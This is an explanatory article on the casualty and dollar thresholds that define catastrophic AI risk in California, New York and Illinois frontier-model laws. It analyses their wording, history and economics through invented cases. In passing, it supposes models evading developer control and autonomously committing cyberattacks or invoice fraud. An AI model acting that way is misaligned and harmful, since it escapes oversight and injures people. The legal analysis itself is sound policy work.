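# Quantified harm thresholds as legal safety standards for frontier AI

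## What a harm threshold is

A harm threshold is the amount of death, injury or property damage at which an event meets a law's definition of a catastrophe. Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, use the same threshold in their laws on frontier models, the general-purpose systems that companies train with the largest amounts of computing. Under all three laws, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must assess the risk of an incident that large, publish how they deal with that risk, and report serious incidents, but they do not have to prove that nobody can misuse their models.

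The idea spread from California to New York and Illinois over two years. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He then convened an expert working group, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and signed a lighter successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Congress had passed no such statute by December 2026. The law firm Crowell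 & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), called the three state laws a de facto national framework because they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

### An invented case

Suppose a company releases a frontier model, and criminals use it to disable a hospital network. Thirty people die, 60 are seriously injured, and the damage is $700 million.

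These numbers exceed the thresholds in some bills but not others. The 60 injured alone exceed 50, so the event is large enough for all three state laws. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that New York's legislature originally set a higher threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. With 90 casualties and $700 million in damage, the hospital case falls below both figures, but it would have exceeded the $500 million that SB 1047 set for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each law also lists the ways the harm must come about, and it is far from obvious that criminals directing a model themselves fit any of them.

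### Three ways to write the law

A legislature could require the developer to prove, before release, that no one could use the model for serious wrongdoing. The company in the hospital case would have had to show that no criminal could get this kind of help from its model. Such a rule is attractive because it keeps a doubtful model from the public until someone resolves the doubt. But a general-purpose model has no finite list of uses to check, and the same skill that helps a hospital's engineers find flaws in their software would also help an attacker. Testing does not provide the required proof either. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that developers find it hard to draw out everything a large language model can do, and that the methods for doing so are still developing.

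None of the three states has adopted this rule, but opponents of SB 1047 said the bill contained it. They claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that every possible use was safe, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible" in a letter. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* accepted the objection if "prove" was taken literally. Such proof would be as difficult as the critics said, but the bill did not require it. At the time of the letter, SB 1047 called for "reasonable assurance", which it expressly defined as less than full or practical certainty. Early versions also included a positive safety determination, a developer's finding before training that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. Legislators later replaced reasonable assurance with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. Brookings judged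 that the change probably meant less rigour in safety but more certainty about what the law required.

Calls for proof of safety continued after the bill. In 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett described a possible executive order under which future models would be released to the public "after they've been proven safe". According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, the order issued in June created only a voluntary programme for giving the government early access to models.

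A legislature could also set no rule in advance and leave the matter to the courts, as is the case wherever no AI statute applies. An article in Lawfare explains that tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them, already puts a general duty of reasonable care on AI developers. A company owes that duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. After the hospital attack, the families and the hospital would sue, and a court would decide whether the company had been careless in developing, storing or releasing the model. Nobody would have to define a catastrophe, because a single death is enough to bring a claim.

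The obvious weakness is that the court acts only after 30 people have died. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan identifies another in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He defends negligence as the main basis of AI liability but argues that liability after harm is inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, because the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models. Society relies heavily on developers to discover those dangers. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must have power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

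The harm threshold belongs to an approach between these two. The law specifies a size of harm and imposes duties based on the risk of it, which apply before anyone is hurt. The company in the hospital case would have had to publish its method for judging whether a model could contribute to an event of this size, and to summarise its findings when it released the model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* likewise distinguishes SB 53 from both pre-approval and liability after harm alone.

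Setting a minimum size of harm leaves the developer with much less to assess. A company has to consider only the ways a model might help to kill dozens of people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property, not every forged letter or petty fraud. But the threshold also excludes smaller disasters. An attack that killed 40 people, injured nobody else and did $900 million in damage would not meet the threshold in any of the three states, and the victims would have to rely mainly on tort law.

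A figure for harm also doesn't settle how sure the developer must be that the harm won't happen. A legislature could, for example, demand near-certainty about a very large harm or ordinary care about every harm. Much of the dispute over SB 1047 confused the size of the harm with the certainty required. Critics attacked a degree of certainty that the bill did not require, while supporters pointed to the size of the harm. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill covered only mass casualties or incidents causing at least $500 million in damage, and that its reasonable care standard did not require anyone to prove anything.

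### Other figures that resemble it

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three other thresholds used in the same debates: limits on computing, on capability and on risk, where risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A harm threshold deals with severity alone.

| Figure | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | How much harm an event does | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
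| Coverage figure | How large the model or its developer is | More than 10^26 computing operations in training; more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Probability threshold | How likely a given harm may be | In US aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing: at most one in a billion per flight-hour |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do in tests | A developer's own line for how much help with a biological weapon is too much |

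Coverage figures determine whose models a law applies to. SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million, carry most of the duties, including publishing a safety framework. Smaller companies with a frontier model still have to report critical safety incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two figures. The $500 million revenue figure is easy to confuse with the one in SB 1047, which was an amount of damage.

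Neither coverage figure measures danger. If the criminals in the hospital case had used a model trained with a tenth of the computing, the casualties would be the same, but SB 53 would not apply to the developer. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because of this problem. He wrote in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a key question was whether to regulate by the cost and amount of computing or by a system's actual risks, and that smaller models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. He did not object in the message to the size of the harm. SB 53 kept a computing figure, but it includes a legislative finding that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law. It also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the coverage definitions, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

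Koessler and colleagues consider computing a very imperfect proxy for risk, but a useful first filter because anyone can measure it early. Capability is a better guide, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found it to be the most common basis for the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. The state laws also rely on capability. They set the harm threshold in the statute, where 51 deaths count as a catastrophe, and leave each large developer to decide which test scores indicate that its model could help cause such a harm.

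The state laws set no probability threshold. They refer to a "foreseeable and material risk" but attach no number to it. A 1 per cent chance per year of a hospital attack on this scale means one such attack a century on average, and a 1 in 10,000 chance means one every ten thousand years. The harm threshold is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which risk is material. Koessler and colleagues sketch a possible fuller rule, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They say nobody should rely on such a rule yet because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Companies have also left out probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faulted one framework for defining severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured, or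 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without giving a probability for any specific risk.

### Fault, strict liability and the burden of proof

Lawyers call rules that apply before any harm *ex ante* and liability that follows harm *ex post*. One country can have both. New York's act expressly leaves all other legal duties and remedies in place, but it gives private people no right to sue for breaches of the act itself. The families in the hospital case could therefore sue for ordinary negligence, but only the state's attorney general could seek a penalty against the company for a breach such as failing to publish its safety framework.

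In negligence, a defendant is liable only for failing to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person would take given the likelihood and size of the harm. Strict liability applies even when the defendant took reasonable care. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the example of a neighbour's dog that slips through a fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays, however good the fence was. A developer that tested its model thoroughly, watched for misuse and was outwitted by the hospital attackers would owe nothing in negligence, but under strict liability it would owe compensation for the harm its model caused.

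Scholars disagree about whether strict liability or negligence is better for AI. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argues for strict liability because nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, so a list of accepted precautions is a poor guide to what a developer ought to do. If developers pay for whatever harm they cause, they have a reason to look for better precautions, and a model that does more good than harm should still be worth building. Ramakrishnan doubts this last point because much of a model's benefit goes to people other than its developer, and negligence can take that benefit into account. The disagreement is about how much of a model's benefit its developer can turn into revenue. If the share is small, making the developer pay for all of the harm could stop models that would have been worth having.

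The burden of proof is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and it determines who loses when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be with AI. Suppose that after the hospital attack nobody can establish whether another month of testing would have exposed the danger. If the families' negligence claim depends on that missing month, they lose, because they must show that the company fell short of reasonable care. Under strict liability they wouldn't have to show this, though they would still have to link the model to the harm. If the company had been required to prove the model safe before release, the same doubt would have counted against the company, and the model would not have been released.

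A public enforcer can face the same difficulty as the families. Under an early version of SB 1047, California's attorney general would have had to prove that a developer's safety plan did not provide reasonable assurance against critical harm. Weil argued that this would be extraordinarily difficult when nobody had yet thought of a better plan.

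## How the laws define a catastrophe

The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk sets conditions beyond the size of the harm. The risk must be serious enough to count, the developer must have contributed to the harm, and the harm must come about in one of three listed ways. If any of these conditions is not met, a disaster many times larger than the harm threshold can still fall outside all three laws.

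### The definition in SB 53

SB 53's definition, as reproduced in AGORA, begins with a "foreseeable and material risk". The statute defines neither adjective. In ordinary legal usage, a harm is foreseeable if a sensible person in the developer's position could have anticipated it, and "material" rules out risks too slight to matter. SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE instead defined a "critical harm" and forbade developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of it. Lawyers usually judge whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing it against the cost of reducing it and the benefits of the activity. SB 53 is wider in this respect because a risk can be material however useful the model is. Developers must assess and disclose a material risk, but nothing in SB 53 itself forbids them to release the model.

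The risk must arise from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. These terms cover the model's whole life. "Storage" includes cases where thieves copy a model the company never released and make a nerve agent with it, and "use" includes damage the model does while the company's own staff are using it for research.

Those activities must "materially contribute" to the harm, a phrase that is also undefined. "Contribute" suggests that the developer need not be the only cause, or even the main one. The text doesn't settle whether a developer could avoid responsibility by showing that the criminals would have caused the same harm with another tool.

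The casualty threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Summaries often shorten this to "50 deaths", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did in its September 2025 analysis of the bill. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* refers to "50+ deaths". The shorthand is misleading because serious injuries count as much as deaths, and the total must exceed 50. An attack that seriously injures 51 people is large enough even if nobody dies. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would also be enough. The statute does not define "serious injury", and a court might have to decide whether it includes, say, lasting psychological harm.

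The alternative threshold is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Meeting either threshold is enough, but an event that falls just short of both does not qualify. Property can be tangible or intangible, so wrecked servers count, and presumably so do erased data and money stolen from bank accounts. Lost income is less clear, because a hospital that cancels operations for a month has lost revenue but not obviously property.

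A separate section excludes falls in the value of equity, such as shares. Without this exclusion, if an alarming headline lowered the share price of a $200 billion company by 1 per cent, the $2 billion loss could count as a catastrophe.

All of this harm must arise from "a single incident", which the statute also leaves undefined. The July 2025 draft was broader, covering harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators had removed "scheme" and "course of conduct" by September.

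Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to someone creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

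The statute requires both the harm threshold and one of these routes. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, lists the casualty and damage figures and the three routes as four alternatives. On that reading, a model that gave expert help with a chemical weapon would qualify even if the weapon could not have hurt more than a handful of people.

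Each route has its own uncertainties. Gluck calls "expert-level assistance" a relatively high standard, and it could exclude simple help even when that was all a would-be poisoner lacked. The list of crimes is short and omits arson and manslaughter, although the July draft had included any "serious or violent felony". Murder and theft also depend on the offender's intent, and the statute does not explain how to judge the intent of software. This problem does not arise for cyberattacks, because the comparison with a human criminal does not apply to them, and evading control need not involve a crime.

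### What the definition excludes

Information that a model outputs does not count as a catastrophic risk if the public can find it elsewhere in substantially similar form. This excludes a textbook account of how nerve agents affect the body, but probably not a working protocol that a model assembles from fragments of 40 scientific papers, because the protocol was not available in that form.

The other source cannot be a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model of any size, so a developer can't defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. SB 1047 excluded only the models it covered, so a small model's answers could make information public. But it also required that an ordinary person be able to access the information, whereas an obscure journal might be enough under SB 53.

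SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military operation, but not the activity of state or foreign governments. It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. Legislators added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and share value to meet opponents' objections, according to the committee's September analysis.

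SB 53 repeats the definition in the chapter that protects whistleblowers, but with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report concerns about one of its smaller models, even though the main duties don't apply to that model.

### The other bills

New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate text) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly text) copy California's definition almost word for word, including the exclusions. Gluck calls the New York and California definitions identical, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes all three laws as using one template.

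*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but that figure comes from the version the legislature first passed, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025). The text of SB 1047 that reached Newsom was the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). Both bills differ from the current laws on almost every element.

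| | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | RAISE as first passed (2025) | RAISE as amended and SB 315 (2026), both matching SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage, except on the weapons route | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, ignoring lost share value |
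| Adding incidents together | Allowed for a series of cyberattacks; otherwise no rule | No rule | Single incident only |
| Routes | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity | Weapons; crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Expert-level help with weapons; cyberattacks and four kinds of crime with no meaningful human oversight; evading control |
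| Causation | The model "caused or materially enabled" the harm | The developer's use, storage or release of the model "caused or materially enabled" the harm, with further tests if a person inflicted it | The developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the harm |

SB 1047 left the most room for judgement. It gave no number for mass casualties, and its last category covered any other grave harm to public safety and security of comparable severity. It did set a monetary threshold of $500 million, which it linked to California's consumer price index. The later laws don't adjust their $1 billion thresholds for inflation, so the real damage needed to reach them will gradually fall.

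The first version of RAISE was the most protective of developers when a person, not a model, inflicted the harm. It counted such harm only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

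These tests mattered most for weapons, since somebody has to release a pathogen. Any developer can foresee that a terrorist might try to misuse a model, but an attack is much harder to describe as a probable consequence of releasing a product that millions of people use peacefully. Read strictly, the tests could have excluded most of the weapons attacks the bill listed. The amended act omits the tests, as Gluck points out, but still allows developers to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

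### The hospital attack under each definition

In the hospital attack, criminals directed the model, killing 30 people, seriously injuring 60, and causing $700 million in damage. Whether the attack counts as a catastrophe depends on both the numerical thresholds in the definition and its other terms.

SB 1047's cyberattack provision would have covered the attack if the model conducted it or gave "precise instructions" for it, even though criminals gave the orders. The bill's definition of critical infrastructure included systems whose loss would be debilitating for public health or safety in the state, and a network whose failure kills 30 people probably fits. The damage exceeds $500 million, so the attack would qualify whether or not 90 casualties are "mass casualties". If the model had only explained in general terms how hospital software tends to fail, the state would have had to rely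 on the bill's provision for comparable harms.

The first version of RAISE would not have covered the attack, because the harm falls below both of its thresholds. That would still be true if twice as many people had been hurt, because apart from harm involving weapons, that version covered only harm caused by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention.

Under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315, the attack is large enough and is plainly a single incident, but it is harder to fit into one of the routes to harm that the laws list. It involved none of the listed kinds of weapon, and the model did not evade anyone's control, although the criminals may have got round the company's safeguards. Only the cyberattack route remains, and whether it covers this attack depends on how much of the sentence the phrase "no meaningful human oversight" applies to.

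Grammatically, the model must act without oversight whether its conduct is a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes. Other readers have interpreted the wording the same way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the route as "Autonomous cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, or theft", and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* also applies the oversight condition to cyberattacks.

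The drafting history supports this reading. In July 2025 the bill had a separate clause for a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about oversight. Legislators then merged cyberattacks into the clause on autonomous crime and deleted "or assist in". Since they removed assistance, it would be odd to read the clause as still covering it.

The hospital attack, with the criminals in charge throughout, most likely falls outside all three state laws, but there is an argument for covering it. SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings include malicious uses and "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers. A state attorney general could add that oversight is "meaningful" only if it restrains the model, which a criminal's supervision does not. This argument has some force if the attackers type one instruction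 and leave the model to find the weaknesses, write the code and shut down the wards by itself, but much less if they choose each target and approve each step.

The July draft's cyberattack route covered the hospital case, but the attack was too small to meet the draft's threshold of more than 100 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Between July and September, legislators halved the casualty figure, which made the attack large enough to qualify, but they also narrowed the cyberattack route so that it no longer covered the case.

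The gap may matter less in testing before release, because a model that can disable a hospital network by itself can usually help criminals do the same. A company that tests for autonomous attacks will therefore learn a good deal about assisted ones. But a model too unreliable to finish an attack alone could still supply a skilled gang with the one step the gang lacked, and the developer could truthfully report that the model posed no catastrophic risk on the cyberattack route. The gap matters more after an attack, because an event outside the definition does not trigger the duty to report harm from a catastrophic risk.

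### A near miss, many small thefts and several models

Now suppose the model attacks the hospitals without human supervision, so the harm clearly arises in a way the laws cover, and the attack leaves 49 people dead or seriously injured and causes $900 million in damage. None of the three state laws treats this as a catastrophe, and the first version of RAISE would not have either. SB 1047 would have covered it on the damage alone.

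Any numerical limit produces cases like this. The exact number hardly matters before an attack, because nobody can predict that it will harm 49 people and not 51. A developer that finds its model capable of harming 49 has in effect found it capable of harming 51. After an attack, the number can determine whether the event counts as a catastrophe. If 49 people clearly suffered serious injuries and two more had urgent operations postponed, the outcome could depend on whether a doctor judges that those two were seriously injured as well.

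The single-incident rule has a larger effect. If a model working without supervision sent false invoices to 10,000 companies over a year and took $1 million from each, the total would be $10 billion, ten times the threshold. Obtaining money this way is theft by false pretense, which the state laws explicitly list. But the most natural reading is that 10,000 thefts from different victims are 10,000 incidents, each involving a thousandth of the required amount.

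The state could argue that one model following one instruction is one incident, however many victims it has. The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would have settled the question in the state's favour, but it was removed, so the argument is hard to sustain. Both older texts would probably have covered the fraud, because neither required the losses to come from one event. SB 1047 applied to $500 million in damage from a model's criminal conduct, and the first RAISE bill to $1 billion in losses. Under the current laws, the fraud is probably not a catastrophe, although a single theft of $1.1 billion from one bank can be.

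One reason for a narrow rule is to keep the definition limited to disasters. If a company could be responsible for the sum of every small fraud committed with its model, almost any widely used model would eventually reach $1 billion. The July wording would have dealt with most of that concern, since unconnected fraudsters do not share a scheme. The final wording also excludes connected frauds.

When an attack involves several companies' models, the statutes do not divide the deaths between the companies. Suppose a group uses one company's model to choose a pathogen and another's to solve its laboratory problems, and the release kills 200 people. How the law treats each company depends on whether its own activities materially contributed and whether a frontier model gave expert-level help. If both conditions are met for both companies, all 200 deaths count for each.

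The laws work less well when the group splits the work into many harmless-looking questions and spreads them over five models. The answers together may make a weapon even though no single answer is expert-level and no single model's contribution is material. Each developer could then correctly conclude that its own model posed no catastrophic risk. SB 1047 expressly mentioned models combined with other software, but only to exclude a model that had not materially contributed to what the other software could do. Neither SB 1047 nor the later laws have a rule for contributions that are significant only in total.

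### Whether the list of routes should be closed

The three current laws count a harm as a catastrophe only if it comes about by one of the listed routes, however large the harm is. SB 1047's list was open-ended because of its fourth route.

A closed list makes the law more predictable for developers. A company can build a testing programme around weapons, autonomous attacks and loss of control, and an official can check whether it has done so. Under SB 1047, the company would also have had to guess which other harms a court might later find comparable, and its right to release its model would have depended on that guess. A closed list also excludes accidents that other rules already govern. If a frontier model inside a prescribing system miscalculates a dose and kills 60 patients, the event exceeds the threshold, but it involves no weapon, attack, listed crime or escape from control. Medical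 regulators and the ordinary law of negligence deal with it.

But legislators can list only the dangers they have thought of, and a disaster may come from one they missed. The list would not cover a model that helped a terrorist build an unusually powerful conventional bomb. On the best reading, it would not cover the hospital attack either, and attacks of that general kind have already happened. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that several companies found their models in use for offensive cyberattacks in the year SB 53 became law. It describes the law's cyber category as autonomous criminal activity.

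Changing a closed list requires new legislation. California's annual review does not cover the list, but the offices that administer the New York and Illinois laws may recommend changes to any part of those laws in annual reports that begin in 2028 and 2029.

Predictability is a good reason to reject a category as vague as "comparable severity", but it does not explain why the list omits human-directed cyberattacks. The July draft of SB 53 also had a closed list, which included "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Developers would have found that wording no harder to understand than the present wording, which requires them to work out what counts as meaningful oversight. Restoring the July wording would oblige companies to assess more situations, including many in which the model played a supporting part. That is a real burden, but it comes from covering more harm, and legislators could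 accept it while keeping the closed list.

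## Where the figures come from

No sponsor or committee in California published a calculation behind the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The closest thing to an explanation comes from Erik Mebust, communications director for Scott Wiener, the San Francisco senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. "We had to pick a number," Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press.

### The $500 million in SB 1047

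By March 2024, the bill already included the $500 million figure in its definition of a "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if it could enable mass casualties through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes it committed autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) called the level of "potential carnage" required "substantial", but did not explain the amount. Wiener did not explain it either, though he did explain the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest models were thought to have used about 10^25, so the threshold would cover only models bigger than any yet trained. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure.

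The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the bill but told the committee that the $500 million figure was "remarkably high" and would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. It wanted the figure removed so that developers would have to deal with any model that could help attack critical infrastructure. It also pointed out that the bill counted property damage from cyberattacks but not from weapons. A radiological device that made a business district unusable without killing many people would have qualified only under the bill's vague category of comparable threats.

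The March text also had the opposite gap, because a cyberattack that killed hundreds of people but destroyed little property would have fallen short of the dollar threshold. By June, legislators had closed this gap by counting mass casualties for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes too (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The $500 million figure stayed, the weapons provision never gained a dollar figure, and nobody specified how many casualties counted as "mass". The committee defended the bill as one that would prohibit a model's use only in "extreme cases", which is a reason for a high threshold but not for $500 million in particular.

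### From 100 people to 50

New York's legislature passed the first version of RAISE in June 2025 with thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion. By 8 July, SB 53 had nearly the same thresholds, at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion. The resemblance suggests copying, but when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the two bills that month, it didn't discuss where either bill's numbers came from.

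The committee did give a purpose for the high threshold, writing that it "creates a regime in which only the most dire situations are captured". It also linked the definition to the report of the expert group that Newsom had convened after his veto, but quoted no casualty figure from the experts. The group advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. Marginal risk is a sensible basis for the list of routes, since a search engine cannot talk someone through making a pathogen. It does not help in choosing a number, because the danger a model adds could kill 20 people or 20,000.

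Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, questioned the figure of 100 at a hearing. "I don't know where you'd get a hundred?" she said to Wiener, according to the San Francisco Public Press. "That seems like a lot."

On 5 September 2025 legislators cut the number to 50 and left the $1 billion figure unchanged. The change to the number is hard to find in the official record. The committee's September analysis lists 13 recent amendments but omits this one, and the floor analysis published by the California Legislature (2025) omits it too. Wiener did not mention it when he described the amendments to the committee on 11 September, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). When the Public Press asked his office why the amendments were made, a spokesperson replied that the staff were unable to answer.

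Bauer-Kahan's objection is the most likely cause, though nobody has confirmed it. The change also burdened developers very little, since the exact number hardly affects how they test a model before release. Most of the other amendments made that day, including the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, helped the industry far more than this change hurt it.

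New York and Illinois later adopted California's numbers along with the rest of its definition, apparently without arguing for them separately. A British limit on the probability of industrial accidents also uses 50 deaths, but Mebust's account contains no sign that anyone borrowed the figure from there.

### Whether 50 deaths match $1 billion

The laws treat either figure as enough, which raises the question of whether the two describe harms of similar size. US agencies compare deaths with money using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,370 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the US Department of Transportation's value in 2024 prices. The department uses it to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost,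 and does not present it as the worth of any particular person.

At $13.7 million each, 50 deaths come to $685 million and 100 deaths to $1.37 billion. The $1 billion figure corresponds to 73 deaths, so neither version of the casualty threshold matches it. A law that equates 100 deaths with $1 billion values each life at $10 million, below the department's figure, while a law that equates 50 deaths with $1 billion values each at $20 million, above it. The September amendment moved California's implied value from one side of the department's figure to the other. Both numbers are crude, so a mismatch of about a third is only a weak criticism.

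Injuries are a bigger problem for the comparison because all three state laws count a serious injury the same as a death, while the Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as "serious" at 10.5 per cent of a life. Fifty-one such injuries come to about $73 million, so the casualty threshold covers events valued at that amount or more, depending on how many victims die.

Keeping the two figures separate also distorts the comparison. If all 49 victims of the near miss described earlier had died, their deaths and the $900 million in damage would come to $1.57 billion by this method, yet the event would not qualify. Fifty-one serious injuries alone would qualify, although they amount to less than a twentieth of that harm. A legislature could fix this inconsistency by counting deaths, injuries and damage in one total, but it would then have to put a dollar value on a human life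 in the statute, which few politicians would want to defend.

### Past disasters as yardsticks

None of the following events involved a frontier model, so they test only the size of the figures.

The nearest precedent for the weapons route is the best-known act of chemical terrorism, the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin. On the usual count, it killed 13 people and severely injured about 50, while roughly a thousand more had temporary trouble with their sight. Without the temporary cases, the total of about 63 is above California's final threshold of 50 but below the earlier one of 100. Halving the threshold made little difference to testing, but it means an attack of this size would count even if a court did not accept the temporary cases as serious injuries.

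Industrial accidents can also reach the casualty figure while falling far short of the money figure. In 2013 a fertiliser depot exploded in the town of West, Texas, killing 15 people and injuring more than 260. The US Chemical Safety Board put insurance-related losses at around $230 million, less than a quarter of $1 billion. Counting the deaths, the accident would exceed 50 casualties if at least 36 of the injuries were serious.

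Cyberattacks tend to do the reverse. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, spread around the world and wiped computers at companies such as Merck and Maersk. Wired reported a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage, ten times the $1 billion threshold. But much of such a total is lost sales and staff time, and the state laws count only damage to or loss of property. Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, most of which presumably worked again afterwards. NotPetya's damage probably exceeds the threshold if erased data counts as lost property, but it may not if only ruined hardware counts.

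The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a clearer case. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Hardly any of this was property damage, since the machines worked again once technicians had removed the bad file. An autonomous attack with the same effects would probably miss the money threshold in all three states, so counting only property damage may exclude more cyberattacks than the dollar amount does.

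### What inflation does

The $1 billion threshold in the state laws is not indexed to inflation, so the laws will gradually cover smaller disasters even if legislators never amend them. If inflation is 3 per cent a year, $1 billion will buy in ten years what $744 million buys now, and it will lose half its value in about 23 years.

The casualty threshold doesn't shrink with inflation, so its value rises relative to the money threshold. The Department of Transportation raises its value of a statistical life as prices and incomes grow, from $9.1 million in 2012 to $13.7 million in 2024, or about 3.5 per cent a year. If that continues, 50 deaths will be valued at $1 billion in the mid-2030s, matching the money threshold by coincidence. After that, the money threshold will be the lower one.

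None of this is urgent, because an error of a few per cent a year is small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast of a cyberattack's cost. Indexing would still be an easy fix, and SB 1047 already contained the wording for it.

### The objection that smaller tolls become acceptable

A numerical threshold for catastrophe can seem to dismiss harms that fall below it. In October 2026, after Politico obtained a draft federal bill by Anthropic that uses California's figures, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarked that killing 49 people and doing $999 million in damage apparently "isn't really a problem". Bauer-Kahan had made a similar point the year before, telling Wiener that every life is sacred.

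The complaint is mistaken about the state laws, because their thresholds set the point where special duties begin, not the amount of harm the law permits. Similarly, federal law defines a mass killing as three or more killings in a single incident, and lets the US attorney general help local police investigate one. Murdering fewer than three people is still a crime, and the number only determines when the extra help is available.

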